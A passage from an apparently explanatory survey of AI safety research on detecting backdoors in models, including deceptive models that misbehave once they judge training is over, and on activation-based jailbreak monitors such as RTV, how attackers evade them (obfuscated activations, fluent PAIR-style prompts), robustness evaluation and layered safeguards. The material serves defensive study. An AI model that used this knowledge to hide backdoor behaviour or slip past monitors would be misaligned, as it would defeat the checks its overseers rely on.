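The best possible confidence is

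$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The VC dimension, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$, is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function giving every possible combination of answers. It measures how flexible the class is. The defender can therefore win almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$.

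To see why the defender fails when $\varepsilon$ is larger, suppose the VC dimension is $v$ and the inputs are $v$ points on which every combination of answers is possible. Changing the answer on one point affects a fraction $1/v$ of the inputs and gives another function in the class, which looks just as plausible as the original.

When $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the defender can train a new function on a limited sample of the suspect function's answers. The sample probably contains no input on which the backdoor changes the answer, so the new function approximates the original. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote on the input being checked, and flags that input if the result differs from the suspect function's answer. A rarer backdoor is easier to detect in this game because the defender can use larger samples.

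ARC estimates that a neural network's VC dimension is roughly its number of parameters, so in a model with a billion parameters, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in a billion. ARC considers this plausible for a deceptive model, because training would tend to remove more frequent misbehaviour.

#### With limited computation

The voting method in the proof takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also study defenders limited to polynomial time. If such a defender can learn a class of functions from examples, they can also detect backdoors in those functions. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no such defender can do appreciably better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. Mahalanobis distance would fail in that worst case, as would every other practical detector.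 Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the construction in the proof, although trained networks are often hard to understand in a looser sense.

Removing a backdoor without detecting it has limits too. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) proves that, for functions with no structure, a defender who can only query the model can't repair it more efficiently than by learning the function from scratch.

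#### A detector that examines the mechanism

Decision trees show how a detector can use a function's internal process. A decision tree checks single bits of the input, one at a time, until it reaches an answer. Christiano and colleagues' detector counts these checks and flags the input if there are too many.

Suppose inputs are uniformly random, each tree has at most 1,000 endpoints, and the detector flags any input that passes through more than 20 questions. It flags a random input less than 0.1% of the time. If the trigger passes through $a$ questions in the original tree and $b$ in the backdoored tree, the two trees disagree on at least a fraction $2^{-(a+b)}$ of all inputs. For a backdoor that affects fewer than one input in $2^{40}$, about a trillion, $a + b$ must be more than 40. Because the trigger is random, $a$ is almost always 20 or less, so $b$ is more than 20 and the detector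 flags the trigger. The detector requires no examples of triggers and only one run of the tree.

Other functions can hide the anomaly better. Christiano and colleagues describe two logical formulas that disagree on only one input. On random inputs, each operation in the backdoored formula receives each possible combination of values at least one-eighth of the time, so the trigger causes nothing unusual at any single operation. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is active on the trigger but almost never on random inputs. Similarly, checking each layer of a language model separately could miss an anomaly.

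The theory applies only partly to models that become deceptive without an attacker. A deceptive model would misbehave when it reasoned that it was no longer in training, not on a random trigger. Training new functions and taking a vote might also recreate the deception, because ordinary training produced it. However, developers can observe the whole training process. In the circuit construction, a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily detect the trigger, and ARC suggests that records of training might help in a similar way.

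### Representation Trajectory Verification

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that attackers can deliberately evade activation monitors, including Mahalanobis detectors. Some designs held up better, and evasion reduced the model's performance on a complex task. Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), the jailbreak defence from *Revisiting JBShield*, is designed to make evasion harder by monitoring something that a jailbreak has to change.

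RTV uses the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama-3-8B, it takes the activations of the last five tokens at layers 18, 25 and 32 and computes the cosine similarity between each activation and that layer's refusal direction. These 15 numbers form the prompt's fingerprint.

The researchers fitted one mean and covariance matrix to the fingerprints of 100 harmless prompts and another to those of 100 openly harmful prompts, using Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. A prompt's anomaly score is the smaller of its Mahalanobis distances to the two groups, so it is high only for prompts that resemble neither. Fitting the detector requires no jailbreak examples. RTV lets openly harmful prompts through and relies on the model to refuse them.

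The first test of RTV used 164 prompts from an attack aimed at another detector, JBShield. The AUROC was 0.99. RTV caught every prompt at a 5% false positive rate and 81% of them at 1%, but the test included only 200 normal prompts, so a 1% rate means two false alarms.

They then gave attackers full knowledge of RTV, including its fitted means, covariances and threshold. The best attack succeeded on 7% of prompts, compared with up to 53% for the attack on JBShield, and took 13 times as many iterations.

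The researchers expected RTV to be robust because the attacker's two aims conflict. To get an answer, the attack has to suppress the model's refusal, which changes the fingerprint. But it also has to make the fingerprint look like that of a harmless prompt at several layers and positions at once to pass the detector. The results fit this explanation. About 95% of the attack prompts overcame the refusal, but few of them also evaded RTV.

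However, the conflict disappears if the model doesn't recognise a request as harmful, because there is then no refusal to suppress. In tests on nine standard types of jailbreak that weren't designed to evade RTV, it caught all the prompts of five types at the threshold for 5% false positives, but only 72% of those from AutoDAN and 58% of those from PAIR. PAIR's prompts read like natural text, and their fingerprints resemble those of harmless prompts. An attacker might therefore do better by disguising a request in fluent text than by designing an attack specifically against RTV.

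The 7% figure is also uncertain because it comes from 100 prompts, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 14%. The researchers tested two adaptive attacks on one model, and neither let the attacker manipulate the model's internal representations directly. RTV is a promising design, but its robustness needs testing by other people and on other models.

### Judging a claim of robustness

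A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) recommends assuming that the attacker knows everything about how the defence works, a long-standing rule in security called Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and impossible to learn from queries. A fixed threshold is a poor secret because users can learn about it by seeing which prompts the service blocks.

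A defence has to be tested against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed to defeat it. Carlini and colleagues consider other tests of very limited use, because existing attacks were designed to defeat existing defences. Random testing is not a substitute, because if a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that only about 58% considered an adaptive attacker.

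Adaptive attacks can succeed much more often than fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences against injected instructions. For Qwen3-4B, the highest success rate of any attack, averaged over the defences, was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. The adaptive tests used 40 cases to which the model was known to be vulnerable, which may explain part of the increase. Automated attacks may be too weak a test, since *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that human attackers are often more successful.

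Some evaluations contain signs that the attack was faulty. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examines an image defence that appeared more robust to a 100-step attack than to a single-step one. More steps should make an attack stronger, so this result was a reason to distrust the test.

The evaluation can also give the defence an unfair advantage. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a defence whose benefit was statistically significant in either three of four settings or none, depending on which text the evaluation supplied to one of the defence's internal inputs. A stronger attack would not have revealed this problem. Tests should therefore give activation detectors exactly the inputs they would get in deployment, including the same system prompt and formatting.

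Researchers who claim robustness should also report recall at a realistic false positive rate, with that rate measured on models and inputs not under attack. Abad and colleagues found that most papers on backdoor defences don't discuss how the defence affects a clean model. Even without an adaptive attacker, one of Gao's monitors had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of bad cases at a threshold set for 5% false positives. Sample size matters too, because an attack that fails in all 100 trials could still have a true success rate of 3%.

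### When combining detectors helps

A second detector helps only if it catches inputs that the first one misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula. If harmful inputs get past two detectors with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between these failures, the chance of getting past both is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2, \qquad \text{where } \sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i - p_i^2}.$$

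If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, the pair misses 1% when their failures are independent and 5.5% when their failures have a correlation of 0.5. If they always fail on the same attacks, the pair still misses 10%.

The correlation has to be measured on the same inputs, unlike the correlations between detectors' AUROCs on the quirky datasets. If researchers attack each detector separately, they learn which harmful requests can get past each one, but the prompts that succeed may differ between detectors. Separate attacks also don't show how well an attacker would do against both detectors together.

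Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards separately, including two activation probes, and compared which harmful requests got through. Successes in two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62, partly because some requests are easier to get answered than others. No pair of safeguards had a correlation measurably different from this, so the experiment gave no evidence that different kinds of safeguard have different weaknesses.

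One of the probes separated ordinary harmful and harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.93, but it blocked none of the adaptive attack's prompts. A separate safety classifier reduced the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but let through 19% of requests under another type of attack.

Combining safeguards also increases false alarms. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from measurements of the individual safeguards that the full system would wrongly refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83% when they tested it.
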